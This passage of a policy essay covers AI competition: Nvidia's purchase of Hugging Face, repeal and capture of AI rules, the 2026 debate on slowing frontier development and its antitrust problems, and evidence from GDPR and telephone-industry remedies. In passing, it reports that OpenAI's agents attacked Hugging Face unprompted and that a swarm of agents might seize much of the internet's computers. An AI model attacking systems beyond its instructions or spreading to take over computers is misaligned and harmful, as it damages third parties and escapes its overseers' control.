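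Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to all models, software frameworks, clouds and computing platforms. Nvidia has some reason to keep the promise, because it sells more chips when people run more models, whoever made them. It would gain little by driving away Moonshot or Mistral.

Nvidia has less reason to be neutral about chips, where it competes with AMD, Google and Amazon. It could test every update to Hugging Face's software on its own chips first, or make the version of a model that runs best on them the default download. It might also learn from private accounts which competitors' chips customers were trying. A general promise of openness would not clearly forbid these practices, because none of them would close the library to anyone.

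The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to an October article, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Reuters based its account of the questions on two unnamed people. CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not its scope, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia replied that Hugging Face would keep working with other cloud and chip companies. The department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider business practices for years, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). Such questions are routine for a deal this large, and the department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law over it.

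Earlier purchases give some support to both sides. In 2018, the European Commission approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, the largest library of software code, because it expected developers to leave if Microsoft closed the site to competitors. GitHub stayed open, and its coding assistant later offered models from Anthropic and Google. Nvidia also promised neutrality when it tried to buy the chip designer Arm in 2020, but the US Federal Trade Commission thought the promise was not enough and sued. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in 2022.

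Authorities can turn such promises into binding conditions, but enforcement may be slow or political. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers fairly. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law in connection with that deal. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it is hard to tell how much the finding was about competition.

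Conditions on the Hugging Face purchase would need to cover the software as well as the library. They could require Nvidia to publish the rules for ranking models, release updates for competing chips at the same time as its own, and keep customers' private data away from its sales staff. An outside monitor with access to the code could check the first two fairly easily. The third is harder to check, because an employee can pass on what they have learned without leaving a trace in the software.

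Users can also protect themselves cheaply. An institution that relies on an open model can store its own copy of the weights and the software that runs it, together with a cryptographic fingerprint of the files. Universities or public libraries could keep public copies of the most important models. Developers would still go to Hugging Face for new releases, documentation and each other's advice, which no mirror could quickly reproduce. But Nvidia would have less to gain from mistreating them if a competing site could launch with most of the same models.

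## Keeping the rules from being repealed or turned to incumbents' advantage

Conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would protect developers only while someone enforced them, and the same is true of every other measure against capture. These measures are meant to constrain powerful people, so whoever introduces them should expect those people to try to remove them, or to reshape them so that they mainly hinder competitors.

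### How friction disappears

Repeal is the most visible way to undo these rules. President Biden's reporting rules for large training runs existed only in an executive order, so President Trump could end them with one signature. A national legislature can also override local rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would displace state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. That power would be stronger than anything in California's SB 53, but a company that wanted to avoid enforcement would have to persuade only one government instead of several.

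Officials can also act outside the usual process. *The Captured Exception*, a newsletter essay, describes a one-page letter that the US commerce secretary sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after the company released two of its most capable models. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both off worldwide, which it did by midnight. There was no court hearing. A government may need to act that fast against a dangerous model, but an official who can do so without a hearing can also use the power against a disfavoured company or excuse a favoured one.

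A legislature can disable an agency by cutting its funding, without repealing the law that created it. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it independent technical advice for about $22 million a year. The office has no staff, although the law that created it is still in force.

Weak enforcement can have the same effect. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain software that helps them choose whom to hire. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the investigators could not tell how many were breaking it.

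Regulatory capture leaves a rule in place but changes whom it serves. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. Each company gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each customer loses too little to fight it. Because almost any rule benefits someone, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the shift.

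A rule can also favour large companies unintentionally, because many compliance costs are the same for every company. Testing and paperwork that cost $10 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only about 0.02% of the revenue of Anthropic, which was approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026.

### The case for slowing down

The 2026 debate on slowing AI tested how people distinguish safety rules from rules that protect the leading companies. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents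 with similar aims could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He did not propose to stop training. He wanted developers to have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to have time to confirm it, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
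2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Others at rival companies shared the worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the expected acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The core of the argument for coordination is the prisoner's dilemma in the headline, in which each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but one that slows down alone loses customers to the others and may not make the world any safer.

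Some people who share Amodei's fears think he asks for too little. In November he followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international deal.

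### The request for a waiver

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly is the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and weigh the harms of most others, such as exclusive contracts, against their benefits.

Safety is a poor defence under that test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress could make such an exception.

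Amodei therefore wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations and government mediation would help. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

In Congress, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, took up the idea of an AI antitrust exemption in a bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in mid-September that senators had also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. That bill is large and has to pass every year, so it is a convenient place for a measure that might not pass on its own.

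On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, seeking an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a class of customers (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, but allege that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an agreement to slow down. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

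A court will have to decide whether several executives who praised the same idea agreed on anything. The case looks weak if the companies spent those weeks exchanging test results, but it would be much stronger if they discussed how fast each would release its models. The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the conduct was risky. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have less reason to ask permission before they cooperate, which would make their cooperation harder to supervise.

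### The charge of entrenchment

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the exemption bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one.

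Another critic, Doescher (2026), argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, an opinion newsletter, compares regulation to a fence that the government sells to companies already on top of the hill. It also raises the question of who would staff the independent auditors, since most people able to judge a frontier model work for a few AI companies or for institutions those companies fund.

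Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous and grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that the head of the company winning the race should not set its speed. In a note on the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors can call on serious government penalties, while a voluntary evaluator can only report what it finds.

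Even a sincere proposal can entrench the company that makes it, so Amodei's motives cannot settle the matter. An equal slowdown would keep the leading company, which in autumn 2026 was Anthropic, in front. But it would also reduce Anthropic's sales and, if the Chinese developers of the best open models did not join, give those models more time to catch up. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the proposal was at most an attempt at regulatory capture, because policy had not yet moved in the companies' favour.

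Rejecting the exemption did not produce a stronger public rule. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord imposes no costs on small rivals, but any signatory can abandon it.

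### Designs that might satisfy both sides

Companies can warn each other about dangerous behaviour without agreeing on how fast to work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources as useful forms of cooperation that companies may avoid for fear of antitrust action. A Lawfare article suggests that Congress create a safe harbour for such cooperation, modelled on the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyber threats.

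Safe harbours need tight limits, because competitors can use cooperation on safety to delay safety measures. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big car manufacturers of using a joint pollution-control programme to hold back the technology by agreeing that none would install it before the others. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI safe harbour could therefore cover test methods, incidents and security flaws, but exclude prices, customers and release dates. Smaller developers should be able to join, and a regulator should receive the minutes of meetings.

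A formal antitrust exemption may be unnecessary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities needs special protection. One option it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. Regulators could also issue clearer guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC are already updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). However, guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

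Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more legal room to coordinate on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. One American law limits damages against research ventures that register with the authorities. Another, the Defense Production Act, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials monitored such an agreement for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could supervise talks about AI in the same way, but this would give the president considerable influence over who takes part.

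A coordinated pause is a harder case. Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent one even if the companies could verify each other's compliance. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks.

A legislature could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. If a statute made every large developer wait before using a new model for AI research, as California's SB 27 bill would, the companies would not need an agreement or a waiver. Amodei's November essay moves toward this approach. Companies would still lobby over the length of the wait, but they would have to do some of it in public, and outsiders could compare the result with what each company had asked for.

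The legislature could also make the leading developer wait longest. On Raschka's measure, the best open model was 93 days behind the best public one in December 2026. If a developer had to wait 90 days before using a new model in research, but only when that model beat every public one, its rivals could use the time to close most of a gap that size. This would answer the charge of entrenchment better than slowing every developer equally. But it would help Chinese developers as much as American ones, so people who fear losing the American lead would oppose it.

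### What Europe's data-protection law did to competition

To test whether regulation entrenches incumbents, economists have most closely studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations use Europeans' personal data since 25 May 2018. It applies to small companies as well as large ones, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services before and after that date. A week after the law took effect, the average website used 15% fewer suppliers. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the supplier market's HHI, the index of concentration used earlier for AI compute, rose by 17%. Most of the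 increase came from suppliers that handle personal data, and from the growing shares of Google and Facebook.

By the end of 2018, websites were using about as many suppliers as before and concentration had fallen back, though it stayed higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely. A plausible explanation is that website owners cut suppliers because they feared fines, then relaxed when regulators issued few. If so, the law stopped favouring Google and Facebook in most categories partly because it had stopped changing what website owners did.

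Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues found a similar result in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. Almost all suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share grew in important markets such as advertising and analytics. Websites also cut their use of suppliers when serving visitors from outside Europe. Because the law applied across the EU on the same day, neither study had a comparison group of similar European websites that were not subject to it, so some of the change may have had other causes.

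The harm to new products may have lasted longer. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million Android apps from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so the fall in entry probably mattered more than the exits.

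Together, these studies are good evidence that a broad rule with uncertain penalties can help large companies, at least for some months. They do not show that regulation always helps them or that the advantage is permanent.

### Rules that apply only to the largest developers

The GDPR affected suppliers as it did because small suppliers had to pay for compliance and websites treated famous companies as the safer choice. An AI law could change both conditions. Exempting small developers removes their direct compliance costs. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

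Customers might still prefer a supplier that a regulator has examined. If hospitals began to treat a frontier safety audit as a mark of quality, exempt companies would lose sales to regulated ones. To prevent this, a regulator could offer small developers a free or subsidised version of the audit, or forbid companies from advertising that they had passed.

The exemption also ends just as a challenger begins to threaten the leaders. A company cannot match OpenAI on less than $500 million in revenue, so a challenger will eventually become subject to SB 53's heaviest duties while it has far less money than OpenAI. A $10 million cost would be 2% of its revenue at that threshold, which is a nuisance but probably not a barrier, given what it must already spend on chips. A required six-month wait could do much more harm, because investors might not fund a newcomer through the delay.

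An *entity-based* rule applies to a company based on its characteristics or spending, rather than to a model based on its training compute. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Such a rule covers unreleased models and risky internal work, and, unlike a compute threshold, it cannot be avoided by training more efficiently. SB 27 combines the two kinds of trigger.

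Rules that apply only above a certain size have their own weaknesses. Many French employment rules begin at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many companies stay just below that number. A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries, so the law has to count the whole corporate group. A secret government project might have no revenue and therefore fall outside the law.

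A fixed spending threshold also covers more companies as spending grows. A developer that spends $100 million on frontier research and quadruples that spending every year would pass SB 27's $1 billion threshold in about 20 months. Linking the threshold to a share of the industry's total spending would keep the rule focused on the leading developers. But outsiders would need reliable figures for every developer, and companies could not easily predict when the rule would apply to them.

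Companies just above a threshold will also lobby to raise it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive asked for a higher limit, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision to $250 billion. The bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve could still have supervised it strictly, but concluded in its own review that the lighter rules and a change in supervisory policy had made its supervision less effective.

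### Making a measure last

Every method of protecting a good rule also protects a bad one:

| Method | What removing the measure takes | How a mistake persists |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A decision by the company's leaders | Only until the leaders choose to fix it |
| Statute | A new law | Legislators may not find the time or votes to fix a bad definition |
| Several independent enforcers | Persuading all of them, or a higher law that overrides them | One mistaken enforcer can block what the others allow |
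| Private rights to sue | A new law, or contracts that send disputes to private arbitration | Companies may settle weak claims, so courts never correct them |
| Size triggers | A higher threshold | A number that suited an earlier market covers the wrong companies |
| Funding outside yearly budgets | A change to the funding law, or a director who declines the money | Legislators cannot easily cut the budget of an agency that misbehaves |
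| Treaty | Withdrawal, usually after a notice period | Other countries must agree to any change |
| Scheduled review | Waiting for the date and blocking renewal | Legislators may leave a known fault until the next review |

A statute is better than a company policy for restraining the company's leaders. OpenAI could rewrite its safety rules while pausing its own work, but it could not have rewritten SB 53. However, a company can correct a bad test within days, so company policy is better for trying an unfamiliar safeguard. A legislature could require a safeguard, let developers choose its technical details, and have an auditor report every change.

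A violation is less likely to be ignored when several agencies can act on it. If three agencies each have an independent 30% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly punishing a harmless project, the chance of at least one such error rises to about 14%. Businesses also object to overlapping enforcement. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, told New York City's council for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that combining civil penalties, private lawsuits, whistleblower bounties and possible criminal penalties would create substantial litigation risk. Letting several bodies investigate, but requiring a court to approve any order that stops a model, would keep much of the protection with fewer of these drawbacks.

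Private lawsuits can continue when governments lose interest. Illinois has let people sue over the misuse of fingerprints and face scans since 2008, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general could enforce, and none did so in court until 2022. But a law's errors can persist too. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, and one company estimated that this exposed it to $17 billion in damages. The legislature took until August 2024 to limit each person to one recovery. The antitrust suit over the AI slowdown raises the same difficulty, since four customers can challenge cooperation that regulators might have approved.

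Funding outside the yearly budget protects an agency from Congress better than from its own director. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 its acting director told the Fed that he needed no money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Funding a regulator through fees on the companies it oversees is also risky if those companies can choose their regulator. Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, switched in 2007 to a regulator that depended on such fees and had a reputation for leniency. An AI regulator should therefore receive a fixed levy from every large developer, and developers should not be able to move their payments to another regulator.

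Treaties can outlast the government that signs them, but countries can leave them. The United States left a treaty banning certain nuclear missiles in 2019 after giving six months' notice. A country that leaves may still be bound by terms it regrets. The Energy Charter Treaty, which many governments now think hinders climate policy, protects existing energy investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. A compute threshold fixed for 20 years would soon be useless, so an AI treaty should fix the duty to inspect and let a technical body revise the threshold.

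Scheduled review would help a legislature keep up with AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should preserve their options because AI may change faster than lawmakers can respond. But a law that expires unless renewed can lapse if nobody acts by the deadline. The American law on sharing information about cyber threats, the proposed model for an AI safe harbour, lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, and companies had no assurance of its protection until Congress revived it in November. Renewal can also become automatic, which can be just as bad. American presidents must renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

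A legislature can decide whether a measure should expire by default according to whose power it increases. Antitrust exemptions and emergency powers should expire unless legislators vote to renew them, since both free powerful actors from a check. Duties to disclose, admit auditors or share access should continue until legislators vote to change them. Otherwise a leading developer could remove them by delaying a vote.

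## What earlier industries show about enforced competition

Governments have tried for more than a century to make room for rivals of dominant companies, but a rule can survive every attempt at repeal and still fail to produce a competitor. Economists have measured the results carefully in a few cases. Much of the best evidence comes from the telephone industry, where regulators tried free patent licensing, a break-up, shared lines and portable phone numbers.

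Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the remedy, so they compare changes in the technologies, places or customers it affected with changes in those it did not. A study's credibility depends on how sound that comparison is.

### Free patents without access to customers

In 1949 AT&T's Bell System ran most of America's telephone service. AT&T also owned Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment, and the two companies shared Bell Labs, where researchers had recently invented the transistor. The Justice Department sued that January to separate Western Electric from AT&T. Seven years later it settled for a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. Bell kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to nearly anyone and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

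Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations roughly measure how much others used Bell's inventions. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) matched about 4,500 Bell patents with 70,000 others from the same year and technology with as many citations before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than expected from the comparison group. The increase was 32% among individual inventors and young, small companies, but only about 6% among everyone else.

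Four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had patent agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the decree. Their citations of Bell's patents did not rise, which makes it less likely that Bell's technologies simply became more popular in 1955.

All of the increase came from outside telecommunications equipment, the market the government had sued over. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could copy Bell's designs for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Free patents worked much better in industries where Bell did not control the customers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 suit with helping the American semiconductor industry get started.

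Like Bell's free patents, open-weight AI models can help many companies build new products, but a would-be rival to the leading developer also needs chips and a way to reach customers.

### Separating the local lines from the rest of Bell

In the early 1970s Bell still had more than 80% of the markets for local calls, long-distance calls and equipment. Competitors complained that its local companies would not connect their equipment or their long-distance services. The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up the local companies. On 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional companies, which had to treat all long-distance carriers equally and could buy equipment from anyone.

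The local companies used that freedom, and Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American telephone equipment makers rose from 259 to 403 within five years. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which Bell had been patenting before the suit with closely related ones in which it had not. Patenting followed the same trend in both groups until 1982. American inventors then filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison implied (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%).

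After the break-up, which many people had feared would ruin Bell Labs, Bell and its successors filed 24% fewer patents than a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, but they produced more of the heavily cited ones. The 24% may overstate the damage. IBM makes up almost half of the comparison, and it may have had new reasons to invest because the government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement.

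The increase in patents is fairly strong evidence that the break-up led to more invention. Companies may also have become keener to file patents, because the United States created a specialised patent appeals court in 1982 and software had recently become easier to patent. But other telecommunications companies also spent more on research, and patents still increased by 16% when software and data patents are excluded.

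This evidence comes from only one break-up, though Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise, of about 15%, in oil-related patents after the government split up Standard Oil in 1911. Because the old records have gaps, they had to identify oil technologies from 1930s patents, which could favour fields that happened to grow after the break-up.

Some of the gains went abroad. In 1978 the United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment. Ten years later it had a $2.6 billion deficit, as foreign manufacturers won customers that Western Electric had once supplied. People who worry about China overtaking American AI developers would consider this a serious drawback.

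The local companies also recombined. After Congress replaced the decree with a new law in 1996, mergers reduced the seven to three by the end of 2006. One of them had bought its former parent and taken the name AT&T. By then, mobile networks and cable companies had given many customers an alternative, so the old monopoly did not return. But a government that separates cloud companies from AI developers would need to keep reviewing their mergers for decades.

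### Policing Microsoft's conduct

A conduct remedy leaves a company intact and regulates how it behaves. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998 for using its Windows monopoly to suppress competition from Netscape, whose web browser might have let software run without Windows. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court agreed the following year that Microsoft had broken the law, but overturned the break-up order.

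In November 2002, a court approved a settlement that barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software. Microsoft also had to disclose how other programs could work with Windows and license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with servers. The settlement came too late for Netscape because Microsoft's browser already had more than 90% of users. AOL, which had bought Netscape, closed Netscape's browser division in 2003.

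The disclosure duties needed years of supervision. Three experts with their own technical staff checked Microsoft's documents and found so many faults that Microsoft had to rewrite much of the material. The decree was due to end in 2007, but parts of it ran until 2011.

European regulators had similar trouble. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price for it, and by April 2006 computer makers had ordered fewer than 2,000 copies, compared with more than 35 million of the ordinary version. Microsoft later promised to show European users a menu of browsers, but failed to do so for about 15 million people over 14 months and paid a €561 million fine in 2013.

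The effects of the remedies against Microsoft are hard to measure because no other company had a product comparable to Windows. *Innovation and Profitability Following Antitrust Intervention Against a Dominant Platform* (2023), by Sruthi Thatchenkery and Riitta Katila, found that companies making software that depended on Microsoft became more innovative but less profitable after the American case. The case may also have made Microsoft too cautious to crush Google, as some people argue, but the web and smartphones were reducing the importance of Windows anyway.

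Microsoft's record shows two problems regulators could face if they try to open phones to competing AI assistants. Ordering a company to offer customers a choice does little if the alternative is no cheaper, and a company that controls the software can break a promise for months before anyone acts.

### Sharing telephone lines

Local-loop unbundling lets competitors rent the wires that run from the established phone company's exchange to people's homes. They install their own equipment in the exchange and sell internet access over those wires. This is the nearest telephone equivalent of making cloud companies rent out compute on equal terms.

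*Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) used data on more than 4,000 telephone exchanges in England and Wales from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009. It compared exchanges that competitors had entered with those they had not, adjusting for lasting differences between places. At first, entry raised the share of lines with broadband by about 2.5 percentage points. This benefit shrank over time, and by the end of 2009 areas with entrants were somewhat behind. Entry therefore led people to adopt broadband sooner but had not increased the number who adopted it by the end of the period.

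Competitors improved broadband service. Nearly a million speed tests from 2009 suggest that their connections were about 19% faster than those of BT, the former state monopoly, after adjusting for distance from the exchange and time of day. BT's connections were no faster where it faced these competitors. Broadband adoption was about two percentage points higher in areas with a rival cable network, and the difference lasted.

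Nardotto and colleagues had no data on prices, so they could not calculate the total benefit to customers. Their study also does not compare unbundling with an unregulated monopoly, because competitors in areas without unbundling could still resell BT's service at regulated prices.

The usual objection to shared access is that companies invest less in infrastructure their competitors can use. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), by Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller, supports this objection. It covers telephone companies in 20 countries over ten years and finds that requiring companies to share their networks reduced investment, both by individual companies and by the industry as a whole. Nardotto and colleagues object that national totals hide large local differences, and British entrants spent around £100,000 on each exchange they joined. Both can be right, since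 entrants may invest in their own equipment while everyone invests less in new lines.

American regulators largely gave up on unbundling. Congress required it in 1996, but the three largest independent companies that sold fast internet over rented lines all went bankrupt in 2001. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) exempted new broadband networks in 2003 and cut back the remaining duties in 2004, after the old telephone companies had won twice in court.

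A duty to share compute could have the same mixed results. Smaller AI developers might build better products on rented chips, but cloud companies might build fewer data centres. Britain's experience with cable suggests that a rival with its own infrastructure puts more lasting pressure on the market than one that rents from the leader.

### Keeping a phone number

Number portability lets customers keep their phone number when they change companies. It reduces only one barrier to switching, so its effect is easier to isolate.

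Countries introduced mobile number portability, which lets customers keep their phone number when they switch companies, at different times. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2009) used these differences to compare 30 countries between 1999 and 2006. Prices fell where companies had to transfer a number within five days, though the effect took about a year to appear. The study found no effect where the limit was longer.

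Britain's early experience shows why the speed of number transfers matters. Transfers initially took 25 days on average, and only 12% of residential customers who switched kept their numbers. When the average fell to five days, that share rose to 18%, and the share for businesses rose from half to 80%. Buehler, Dewenter and Haucap (2006) also concluded that speed and charges explain part of the difference in use between European countries. Lyons had data only on legal time limits, not actual waiting times, so strict limits may partly reflect stricter regulators in general.

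In the United States, every large city got mobile number portability on the same day in November 2003. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) estimates that prices then fell by 5.4%, though the estimate shrinks to 2.1% without the months at either end of the data. Like the GDPR studies, this one has no untreated market for comparison, so other changes could explain part of the fall. An earlier study of American toll-free numbers, which had a comparison group, found a similar reduction of 4.4%.

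The average price drop combines very different savings. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* found that once customers could keep their numbers when they switched carriers, prices fell by $8 a month for the largest calling plans but by only 50 cents for the smallest. Customers who most needed to keep their numbers had probably been paying extra because switching meant losing them.

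Easier switching also helped the strongest network. AT&T's wireless business had the worst service quality in Chen and colleagues' data, and Verizon had the best. The two companies cut prices by about the same amount, but AT&T's wireless business lost more than a fifth of its market share within months, while Verizon gained customers. Customers got better service, but in October 2004 a larger competitor, Cingular, bought AT&T's wireless business, leaving them with one fewer company to choose from.

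The same could happen with AI. Portable data and agent histories protect customers from a supplier that treats them badly. But if one developer has a clearly better model, easy switching lets everyone move to it faster.

### Years from complaint to effect

| Case | Complaint or rule | Remedy begins | First measured effect | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's free patents | January 1949 | January 1956 | More citations in 1955 | 6 years |
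| Bell's break-up | November 1974 | January 1984 | More patents in 1983 | 8–9 years |
| Microsoft, United States | May 1998 | November 2002 | No reliable date | At least 4.5 years |
| British line sharing | December 2000 | January 2001 | Entrants had 2% of broadband lines in 2005 and 25% in 2007 | 5–7 years |
| American mobile number portability | July 1996 | November 2003 | Lower prices by mid-2004 | 7–8 years |

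The table leaves out cases that produced no remedy, such as the suit against IBM that the Justice Department filed in 1969 and dropped in 1982.

AI companies could change greatly in that time. If OpenAI and Anthropic held most of the world's compute within five years, as in Epoch AI's naive projection, a remedy that took as long as either Bell case would come too late to prevent it. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and at that pace the nine years between the second Bell suit and the break-up would cover more than 45 generations of models.

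Most of the delay came before the remedies began. American mobile prices fell within months after number portability began. Citations to Bell's patents rose before the 1956 decree took effect, probably because Bell had proposed free or cheap licences in 1954 and other companies expected them.

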